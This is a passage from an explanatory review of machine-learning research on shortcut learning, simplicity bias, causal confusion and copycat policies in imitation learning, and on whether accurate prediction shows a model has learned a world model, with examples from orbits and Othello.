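Their experiment with the coloured digits supports this. They added a penalty on large outputs, which stops colour from driving m very high, and test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. When they removed the digits and left only the misleading colour, the new network scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary one. So it had also learned colour, but was less confident about it, and shape could outweigh colour when both were present. The researchers used the test data to choose their settings, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for the method's usefulness.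 Starvation can also help, since a network that has already learned the right feature is less likely to fit noise.

### Simplicity bias

Starvation favours whichever feature the network learns first, and that is often the simplest one. Many researchers had credited this tendency, called simplicity bias, with making networks generalise well. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, looked for its drawbacks. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a classifier needs to make the best use of it. A feature that separates the classes at a single threshold needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along a line, the feature needs four.

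In one data set, any one feature was enough to predict the label perfectly. One feature was simple, needing only a single threshold, and the others were complex, with five bands each. The trained networks relied entirely on the simple feature, even with 249 complex ones available. Scrambling it reduced them to guessing, while scrambling all the complex features made almost no difference to their outputs. In an image version, each picture had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks ignored the vehicles, although one of the four designs could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on that task.

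Minimising the average error is enough to explain why networks learned the shortcut in the coloured digits, because it was the better predictor. It doesn't explain another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, in which the simple feature was right 95% of the time and every complex one 100% of the time. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data of the same kind. When trained on data without that feature, they learned the complex ones and scored 100%. The networks that relied on the simple feature had a training accuracy between 98% and 99.9%, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions to it instead of learning a complex feature that was always right.

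These experiments use artificial data partly because "feature" has no general definition, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out. A more general argument comes from Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*. They draw on a result about Bayesian inference, which weighs every possible setting of a network's weights by its prior probability and its fit to the data. For large data sets, the solution that wins is roughly the one with the lowest value of

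nℓ + λ log n,

where n is the number of training examples, ℓ is the solution's average penalty and λ measures its complexity. Suppose a simple solution has a penalty 0.01 higher than a complex one, but a λ that is lower by 10. The simple solution wins until n reaches about 9,100. If the two fit the training data equally well, the simple one always wins, and more data of the same kind only increases its lead. Networks learn by gradient descent rather than Bayesian inference, so this is only a reason to expect the bias.

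### Predictive features and easy features

Networks can favour a feature that is easy to extract over one that predicts the label better. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) showed this in *What shapes feature representations?* by training networks on inputs of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits carried an easy feature, which a weighted sum could detect, and the other half carried a hard feature, which depended on combinations of digits. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it agreed with the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature agreed 90% of the time.

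In experiments with pictures of coloured, textured shapes, networks trained on two equally predictive features favoured the one that a linear readout could recover more accurately from an untrained network with random weights. Colour was the easiest to recover and the most favoured, followed by shape and then texture. Networks trained on ImageNet favour texture over shape, so the order depends on the pictures as well as the network.

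Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied a feature's predictivity and availability independently. They gave each example two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut, and mixed both into an input of 100 numbers. Predictivity was how often a feature's sign matched the label. They fixed it at 90% for the core feature and set it at various lower levels for the shortcut. To make the shortcut more available, meaning easier to extract, they multiplied it by a larger factor before mixing, which made its signal bigger without changing its predictivity.

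The two features were correlated, so even the statistically best classifier would make some use of the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues measured how much more each network relied on the shortcut than that classifier would. The networks relied on it too much when it was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the scale of the core feature, and the excess grew with network depth. Linear networks showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it.

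They also derived a rule for wide networks with one such layer. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero. For features that are right 90% and 85% of the time, μ is 1.28 and 1.04, so the network would be more sensitive to the less predictive one once its scale was about 1.24 times the other's. The rule depends on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias, but not its size.

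In images, the size of an object had a similar effect. A standard image network learned from pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. It relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. Backgrounds usually take up more of a picture than the object does, which may be why networks so often rely on them. Size and simplicity can favour different features, though. The dashboard lamp, for example, is simple but small. A feature's availability is also harder to separate from its predictiveness outside designed data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label.

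### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the object. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with Waterbirds, a data set for telling waterbirds from landbirds in which photographs of birds are pasted onto scenes of land or water. The background matches the bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training pictures. An ordinary network scored 73.8% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, but 93.7% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. A network trained without any mismatched pictures scored 38.4% on the worst combination, but 94% on grey. Both networks could recognise the birds, but the background often had more influence on their predictions.

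The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers but replaced the last one with a new layer trained on a small set in which all four combinations of bird type and background were equally common. In their main comparison, this raised accuracy on the worst combination from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy, weighted to match the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. So the original network's earlier layers represented the birds well, but its last layer gave those features too little weight. Similarly, the driving model that Cercola and colleagues studied registered obstacles but still planned paths into them.

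These networks were trained on ImageNet before Waterbirds, so they may have already learned about birds. But Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same in networks without pretraining, using pictures with a simple image above a complex one. A readout could usually recover the complex half, even from some networks that scored 0% when the two halves disagreed. It worked much less well for digits above cars and trucks when the digit predicted the label perfectly, the case Shah and colleagues studied. Hermann and Lampinen could recover their hard feature only from networks that used it. So whether a network represents a cause it doesn't rely on seems to depend on how much harder the cause is to extract than the easier feature, and on whether the training data include any exceptions to the easier feature's link with the label.

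Retraining the last layer doesn't always restore the intended feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on medical data it can improve results for the worst-performing group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. When an ImageNet network was shown objects with misleading textures, retraining its last layer raised the share of choices based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training a whole network from scratch on pictures without the usual textures raised that share to 81.4%. Last-layer retraining also needs a balanced set of examples, so someone has to know what the shortcut is.

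### Large pretrained models

Most of these experiments used small networks or narrow data sets. Models trained on billions of captioned web pictures get far more examples that break a shortcut, so they might be expected to avoid the problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 such models, with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Each model classifies a picture by finding the description that fits it best. In one test, the models classified people's hair colour, and the possible shortcut was the person's sex. In another, they had to tell city cars from country cars, and there were two possible shortcuts, the background and a nearby object such as a traffic light or a cow. The researchers scored each model on the combination of category and shortcut features that it classified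 least accurately.

| Rank correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | Hair colour, worst group | Cars, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at ordinary recognition, but size hardly predicted how well they resisted two shortcuts at once. In comparisons where only size varied, scores on the cars rose with size in 12 cases and fell in 13. Three models with ImageNet accuracy between 83% and 85% ranged from 31.2% to 86.4% on the cars. The amount of training data predicted resistance better, and its quality seemed to matter too. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the cars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to filtering alone, but that claim is too strong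 because the filtered collection had other improvements and the averages cover different models.

Models that answer questions about pictures can take another shortcut by ignoring the picture. *MMGist* (2026) gave five recent small models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the questions from several standard tests without the images. On a test about diagrams, they answered 66.7% of the questions correctly, using general knowledge or clues in the wording. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the diagrams, though this result doesn't show that models ignore diagrams when they have them.

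Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for misleading features in pictures. For example, a model may say it is raining because someone has an umbrella, even though the sun is shining. The researchers started with 55,911 questions from existing tests, took the ones GPT-4o got wrong, and kept 124 in which a misleading feature seemed to explain the error. Fifteen models scored between 15% and 38% on these questions, below the 41% expected from guessing, and between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same tests. Choosing questions that a strong model had failed makes the gap look larger than it would be in everyday use, so the result shows that these shortcuts exist, but not how common they are. The newest models in the study, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind today's best.

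A warning about misleading features raised GPT-4o's score on the 124 questions from 16% to 42%. Further training had a larger effect on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Training it on artificial pictures of some of the shortcuts raised its score on questions about other shortcuts from 35.2% to 78.4%. But its performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%, probably because it now relied less on features that usually point to the right answer.

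## Do imitators learn what caused the expert's actions?

An image classifier that relies on backgrounds does well until someone gives it pictures with unusual backgrounds. A network trained by behavioural cloning causes a distribution shift itself as soon as it takes control, as in the brake-light example. Braking turns on the lamp, slows the car and stops the scenery moving, and all of these effects appear in what the cameras see next. When the network is driving, its own actions produce these effects, so a rule such as "brake if the car has been braking" makes it repeat whatever it last did, right or wrong.

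### Adding the previous action

De Haan and colleagues tested this by giving imitators extra information in MountainCar (driving an underpowered car out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and three Atari games. One network received the usual observation plus the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a small symbol drawn on the game screen. A second network, with the same design and training demonstrations, received random noise instead of the extra number, or the screen without the symbol.

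Both networks had almost no error on demonstrations held back from training. As the number of demonstrations grew, the network that wasn't given the previous action approached the expert's score. The network that was given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, this second network predicted the expert's moves better than the first but played worse.

The same pattern appears when nobody plants the previous action in the input. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier study of driving in the video game GTA V, where one network saw the car's recent positions and the other did not:

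| | With history | Without history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Giving the network history improved its predictions but made its driving much worse. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion, but the table doesn't show which part of the history the network relied on.

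### Searching for the right causes

Their remedy treats the problem as a search. Suppose an observation consists of n separate features, each of which either influences the expert's action or does not. That gives 2ⁿ possible causal graphs: 8 for MountainCar with its three numbers, but over a billion for a game screen summarised in 30. Training a separate policy for each graph would be hopeless, so de Haan and colleagues trained one network to cover them all:

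action = f(X ⊙ G, G).

Here X is the list of features and G is a list of ones and zeros, one for each feature. Multiplying them elementwise (⊙) sets a feature to zero wherever G has a zero. The network also receives G, so it can distinguish a masked feature from one whose value happens to be zero. During training, G changes at random and the network learns to predict the expert's actions from the remaining features. Fixing G after training gives a policy that can use only the chosen features.

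The demonstrations can't show which G is right, because including the previous action improves the fit. The second stage therefore collects new evidence in one of two ways. The program can pick a G, run the policy for a whole episode and record the total reward. It repeats this, using linear regression to estimate how much each feature adds to the reward and trying promising combinations more often. If an expert is available, the program can instead find the situations where the candidate policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do in them, and keep the G whose policy best matches the answers.

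On MountainCar and Hopper, both methods found the true causes. The trial-run method took tens of episodes, whereas a rival method that also practises in the environment needed about 1,500 on Hopper. DAgger, the usual remedy for distribution shift, asks an expert to label the situations the imitator reaches. It needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to earn rewards similar to those of the expert-query method. In Pong, trial runs led the program to discard the planted symbol and keep the ball and paddles. The expert-query method did not work on the Atari games.

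Trial runs need a reward signal, which imitation is meant to make unnecessary. The search also needs features that are already separate. When the researchers used a random rotation to mix MountainCar's three input numbers, the reward after 20 expert queries was −165 instead of −140. Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *Imitating, Fast and Slow*, leave the policy unchanged and add planning, using a simulator and a reward function learned from the demonstrations. When the input included the previous action, planning raised a simulated walking robot's average return from 2,052 to 3,891, compared with 4,585 for the expert.

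### Copycat policies

An imitator that sees two successive frames can often work out the expert's previous action from the difference between them, and may learn to repeat it. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the observations make the last action easy to recover. In their example, a car is waiting at a red light. A policy that repeats the expert's previous action is wrong in only one frame of the recording, when the light has turned green and the driver sets off, but on the road it would never set off.

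To look for copycats, they cloned experts on six simulated robots, giving each policy the joint positions from the last two frames but no velocities. They trained another network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. The clones' actions were easier to predict than the expert's on all six robots, and on Hopper the prediction error was eight times smaller for the clone. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some cheetah-like robots never started moving.

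Policies given two frames scored higher than policies given one on five of the six robots, so removing the history would be a poor solution. Wen and colleagues instead trained a second network, an adversary, to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to make this difficult. The adversary was also given the correct next action, so training pushed the policy to discard only information specific to the previous action, not information the two actions share.

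With a further step that compressed the features, the walking robot's reward rose from 592 to 1,296, about half of the expert's 2,428. On Hopper, the adversary alone made the policy about ten times worse at predicting the expert's next action, but more than doubled its reward. Wen and colleagues could run De Haan and colleagues' method on four robots, and it earned less than plain cloning on all of them. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method's failure to separate the features. Their own method brought no significant improvement when the input was images.

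Recent results on giving robots longer histories are mixed. *BPP* (2026) reports that adding history still often hurts. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise, have the opposite problem of often missing links between past and future actions that the task requires. Its method, which included training the policies to predict past actions as well, tripled their performance. But *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that predicting past actions did not always help, and credits part of the gain to freezing the network that processes the images.

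An imitator can also use history for the right reason. The robot policy in *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) is built on a pretrained video model and must count the objects it has moved. When the researchers masked one completed move in the recorded video, the policy's count fell by one.

### Is this a causal error?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) accept that imitators come to rely on past actions but dispute the explanation. They argue that a common cause misleads a learner only if the learner can't observe it, and that the policy in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could observe every relevant variable. Cloning would therefore recover the expert's policy, given unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to represent that policy. The invented driving recording fits this argument. "Brake when the light is on" is wrong in 4 of its 1,000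 frames, but "brake when a pedestrian is in the road" is never wrong, so a good enough learner with enough such frames would learn the pedestrian rule.

On this view, the real problem is feedback. A small mistake changes the imitator's next input, which leads to more mistakes. If the imitator errs with probability ε at each of T steps, the standard worst-case bound on the total number of mistakes is T²ε, because one early mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, and it may then go wrong at every later step. With an expert available to correct it, the bound can fall to about Tε. For 1,000 steps and one error per thousand, the bound falls from 1,000 mistakes to about one.

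Spencer and colleagues think many real problems lie in between. If the imitator visits no situation more than C times as often as the expert did, the bound for plain cloning is CTε. When C is 10, that is 10 mistakes in the same example. A simulator can then be used to estimate which situations the imitator gets into, so that training can give more weight to demonstrations from them. If the estimate is good, this brings the bound back to about Tε without further help from the expert.

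They also found that plain cloning did nearly as well as the expert on most standard benchmarks. With 25 demonstrations, it scored 5,349 on a walking robot, compared with the expert's 5,496. Others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor results from cloning, but better optimisation and different networks gave reasonable ones, so some of the reported failures reflect how the researchers trained their imitators. However, the benchmarks where cloning did well let the policy see the robot's full state, while Wen and colleagues had hidden the velocities.

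The two diagnoses are compatible. Causal confusion is about which input a policy relies on, and feedback is the reason that relying on it does so much damage. The practical disagreement is over whether more demonstrations would help. They can help when the cause is visible, but Spencer and colleagues concede that if causes are hidden, the policy would perform poorly even with unlimited data.

In one case from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot must cross a windy maze without observing which way its body faces. It has a compass, but the wind disturbs the reading. Ordinary imitators rely on the compass and turn into walls when the wind changes direction. The causal methods exclude the compass and learn to navigate from position, joint angles and velocities.

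### Taking one's own actions as evidence

Hidden causes create a further problem for models that predict a sequence and also write part of it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that show the expert's choice and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In the recordings, an opened box always contains the prize. If the model has to choose, it can only guess, but if it then treats its own guess like an expert's choice, it will be certain of finding the prize:

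P(prize | open box 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2.

Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. It gets worse over many steps, as they show with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model that imitates the expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, change by a factor of

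(0.6 / 0.1) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 2.

The probability that machine 3 is the best therefore rises from 20% to 33% after a loss. If the model treats its choice as an intervention, the first factor disappears and the probability falls to about 8%. Ortega and colleagues simulated the self-deluded model three times. In one run, it chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only 5 times, although machine 1 was the best. It also settled on a wrong machine in another run. The model that treated its past choices as interventions ended up mostly choosing machine 1 in all three of its runs.

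The remedy for self-delusion is to let the model act during training while an expert shows what they would have done at each step. The model is trained to predict the expert's action, but the sequence continues from the action the model took. This resembles DAgger, but DAgger is meant to reduce the errors a student makes in unfamiliar situations, so it adds little once the student predicts the expert exactly. Self-delusion remains a problem even for such a student, however much data it has.

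Recordings alone can't provide this training, because once the model departs from what the expert did, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a case where the prize was somewhere else. Ortega and colleagues concluded that the learner needs assumptions about the hidden cause, but left open how to supply them. The problem is negligible when the observations already reveal the hidden cause, as they do in many practical tasks.

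They apply the same argument to language models that continue their own text. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a related effect in long series of simple steps, such as keeping a running total, where a model's past errors made new ones more likely. Showing the model only its most recent turns reduced the effect, but asking it to check its work did not fully remove the effect. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that the effect did not depend on size among models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, but disappeared in thinking mode, where the models reasoned in writing before answering. The effect may be self-delusion, since a record full of errors looks like the work of an unreliable author, but the models could also be continuing a pattern.

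### Does scale cure it?

The most direct test of scale in imitation is *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected more than 8,300 hours of people playing 3D games, and trained models with between 150 million and 1.2 billion parameters to predict the players' key presses and mouse movements. The models received past actions as well as images, a setup that usually leads a model to copy those actions. The researchers included past actions because they made the play look more human, with the models holding a key down for several frames before switching, as players do. Models trained with little data, and without a separate small network to decode the actions, showed pronounced causal confusion.

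They first built a toy version of the brake light. A small network sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake was on in the previous frame, and three random numbers. The correct policy is to brake only for the obstacle. To measure how well a network has learned this, they compare two situations that pull the cues apart:

c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on).

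A network that brakes equally readily in both situations scores 0. One that is a hundred times as likely to brake for the obstacle scores about 4.6 (with natural logarithms), and a perfect policy would score infinity. All the networks with at least one nonlinear layer found an approximately correct policy, and deeper ones found it faster. A purely linear network made no progress, even though it could represent the right policy. The toy problem is an easy case by Spencer and colleagues' standards, because the obstacle is always visible and completely determines the action.

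Nobody can list the true causes of each key press in a commercial game, so for the large models the researchers measured how much the output depends on the images. They take a sequence of frames o and past actions a, and replace some of the frames at random with frames from another scene in the same game. This gives a corrupted sequence õ, while the actions stay the same. The causality score adds up the change in the model's predictions over every sequence b in a batch and C checkpoints within each sequence:

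score(f) = Σ_b Σ_c KL( f(o_bc, a_bc), f(õ_bc, a_bc) ).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A model that only copies past actions would score 0, because changing the frames would not affect its output.

The score rose with both model size and the amount of data, except with the smallest data set, which had 30 million frames compared with about 500 million in the largest. Yue and colleagues suggest that simply scaling up may be one practical solution to causal confusion. The results are good evidence of this for the copycat problem, because every model had access to past actions, and the larger models trained on more data relied more on what was on the screen.

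The score doesn't show that the models relied on the right things on the screen. A driving policy that braked for a dashboard lamp could score well, because the lamp is part of the image. The score also depends on confidence. If swapping the frames reverses a model's probabilities for two keys from 80–20 to 20–80, the divergence is 0.83. A reversal from 99–1 to 1–99 gives 4.50, although the more likely key changes in the same way. This may help explain why the score kept rising after models had begun to overfit and their predictions on new data were getting worse. At some points in training, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 30 million frames scored higher than the same model trained on 500 million. The researchers therefore compared models at the point where each predicted new data best.

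The evidence from actual play is more mixed. In a simple racing game, the four models took 42, 37, 44 and 37 seconds per lap, from smallest to largest. The largest model did best in a simple shooting game, and the researchers preferred its play in commercial games in blind comparisons of videos. The full data set also included corrections (less than 1%), in which a person took over after a policy's own actions had got it stuck, so the data were not purely recordings of experts.

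### A shortcut that more data leaves in place

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe a shortcut that more data cannot remove. They start with a large robot model that is competent but imprecise, and leave it unchanged. A small additional network, the residual head, learns to correct it. Whenever a human operator takes over, the head receives a training label equal to the operator's action minus the action that the large model had proposed:

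label = a_h − a_b.

It seems natural to let the head see the proposed action a_b, since that is what it has to correct. Guo and colleagues prove that this defeats the purpose. If the head outputs Δ, its error is

Δ − (a_h − a_b) = (a_b + Δ) − a_h,

which is also the error of a policy that tries to predict the operator's whole action from the same inputs. So the head can do no better than learn the whole action and subtract the large model's proposal. For example, if the operator turns a joint to 34° when the large model proposed 30°, the label is +4°. If the proposal had been 25°, the label would have been +9°. A head that can see the proposal fits both cases by predicting 34° and subtracting. The robot then adds the proposal back, it cancels, and the large model no longer contributes anything.

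Their solution is to withhold the proposed action and give the head only the size of the proposed movement. In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the large model succeeded 57.5% of the time by itself and 95.0% with the correction. When the head also received the proposed action, success fell to 40.0%, and in many failures the gripper hovered over the target until time ran out. The pad's overlap with the target area was still better than with the large model alone (50.9% against 39.3%). The comparison used only a few trials.

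In Yue and colleagues' games, the previous action is only correlated with the next one, so a copycat policy makes an error every time the player changes keys. Each extra hour of play therefore adds evidence against copying. In Guo and colleagues' setting, however, the label includes the proposed action by definition, so a policy that cancels that action fits every example exactly.

More data could still help. Cancelling the proposal leaves a clone of the operator, which would succeed at the task if it were good enough. But a small network would have to learn to copy the operator from only a few corrections, in situations where a much larger model had failed. In a real socket-insertion task, for instance, the operator provided two hours of corrections, which were enough to raise the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3% when the proposal was withheld.

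Withholding an input works here because the engineers know which one causes the problem. Guo and colleagues point out that most other known cases have also needed their own fixes, and that nobody has shown that any of these fixes works in another case.

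## Does accurate prediction show that a model has learned the mechanism?

A model can use the right inputs and predict almost perfectly without having learned the mechanism behind what it predicts. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and he could predict where a planet would be without knowing why it moved that way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that pulls the planet towards the sun. The two accounts give the same predictions for an undisturbed planet, but only Newton's laws also determine how a planet moves after a collision. Accurate predictions of ordinary orbits therefore can't show which account a model has learned.

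### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated solar systems. Each of the 10 million training sequences listed the positions of a sun and up to ten planets at intervals of either a week or six months. The training data totalled 20 billion tokens, the units a transformer reads and predicts. On solar systems it had not seen, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets hadn't moved.

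The researchers then asked the model for something else. By Newton's law, the force between a sun of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at distance r is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. They fine-tuned the model, meaning that they trained it further on a small new data set, to output this force instead of the next position. Given the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. Next they fine-tuned it on about 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on others. They supplied two known forces from each test system, so that only the effect of distance remained to work out. Finally they ran a symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the model's predictions. The search returned five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was

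F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

and three of the five left out distance altogether.

The same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the researchers replaced the transformer with a simple method that looked up the most similar known cases by their true masses, positions and velocities. Three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did poorly when they had to fill in the forces along an orbit from ten examples, although the researchers did not tell them that the numbers were forces.

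Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas support a weaker claim, because each sample was a random selection of 1,000 predictions from the same fine-tuned model, which had only one way of computing forces. If its predictions follow no simple formula, the search can return a different poorly fitting formula each time. The experiment does establish that a model that predicted orbits almost perfectly failed to follow the inverse-square law, even after training on thousands of examples of it.

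### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It relies on the idea that a world model sorts inputs into states. In a board game, for example, two sequences of moves that produce the same board lead to the same state, and anything that depends only on the board must be the same for both. The researchers invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state, fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each, and look at how it extends the task to new inputs. Two measures summarise the results:

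R-IB = P(same prediction | same state),

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states).

R-IB measures how far the model respects the states, and D-IB how far it distinguishes them.

Four inputs are enough to see how this works. A counter starts at position 1 on a line and makes three moves, each of which is either a step to the right or a stay:

- A: right, stay, stay (ends at 2)
- B: stay, stay, right (ends at 2)
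- C: right, right, stay (ends at 3)
- D: right, stay, right (ends at 3)

Each task labels position 2 with a 0 or a 1, and position 3 likewise, which makes four possible tasks. The model learns each task from two examples: "stay, right, stay", which ends at 2, and "stay, right, right", which ends at 3. A model that tracks the position can fit both examples, and so can a model that looks only at the last move. They label the four new inputs differently:

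| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | Model that tracks position: A, B, C, D | Model that uses the last move: A, B, C, D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

A and B share a state, and so do C and D. The model that tracks position always gives both members of a pair the same label, so its R-IB is 1. The last-move model does so in only two of the four tasks, so its R-IB is 0.5, no better than chance.

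D-IB compares inputs in different states. The model that tracks position gives them the same label half the time, because half the tasks label both positions alike, so its D-IB is 0.5. The last-move model always gives the same label to A and C, and to B and D. For the pairs A and D, and B and C, it does so half the time. Its labels match 75% of the time on average, so its D-IB is 0.25. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that a perfect model scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0. Both measures are needed, because a model that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB and one that guesses at random has a perfect D-IB.

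For orbits, the researchers used 100 tasks whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The model often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states. This kind of test shows what a model readily uses when it learns a new task. It doesn't prove that the network lacks the quantities that seem to be missing, because fine-tuning on 100 examples may fail to use them.

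### Boards with the same legal moves

Othello is a game in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Li and colleagues cite a network trained only on lists of moves, whose internal activity a simple readout could turn into the state of the board. They also note that later investigators found that the network used a variety of brittle rules of thumb.

Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on 20 million games, after which more than 99% of each network's top predictions were legal moves. They then applied the probe, and compared these networks with untrained ones of the same design:

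| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained on Othello | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained on Othello |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Learning Othello made every network except the transformer more consistent about sequences that lead to the same board. It also made all five networks worse at telling different boards apart.

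The likely reason is that different boards can allow the same moves. A network that only has to name a legal next move doesn't need to distinguish these boards to get that move right. The transformer's D-IB was 0.625 for boards with different legal moves but 0.458 for boards with the same ones, and the other four networks had similar gaps. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reproduce the whole board, its version often had some squares wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true board.

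This partial knowledge of the board was still useful. A transformer trained on Othello correctly said which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that training. Vafa and colleagues also say that networks with better probe scores do better on such tasks. They combine the two measures into a single ratio, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and report that its correlation with accuracy is between 0.48 and 0.96 on three tasks, but they omit the sign. Recalculating from their published scores gives correlations of the same size but negative, so the networks with higher ratios were less accurate. Much of the negative correlation comes from the untrained RNN, whose nearly random guesses give it a D-IB close to 1 and by far the highest ratio, so the two measures are more informative separately.

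### Kepler's model or Newton's?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on orbits to the way the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and given every bin its own token. A network starts training with a random list of numbers for each token, so it has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had only partly learned this. A linear readout of the coordinates from the tokens had an R² of about 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. They argue that a network without an accurate map of positions can't work out distances, and therefore forces. But the network may have stored the map in a form that a linear readout misses, and its accurate predictions suggest that it kept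 the fine detail somewhere.

In a simpler test with waves, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

With ten times as many bins, a network therefore needs about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues made three changes. They gave the network continuous coordinates instead of tokens. This made small errors build up when the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, sometimes until the planet fell into the sun, so they also added random noise to the past positions during training. The third change was to limit how many past positions the network could see. They then used linear readouts to look for two sets of quantities inside it, the force on the planet and the shape of its ellipse:

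| | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R² for force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for the shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Error in long forecasts | higher | lower |

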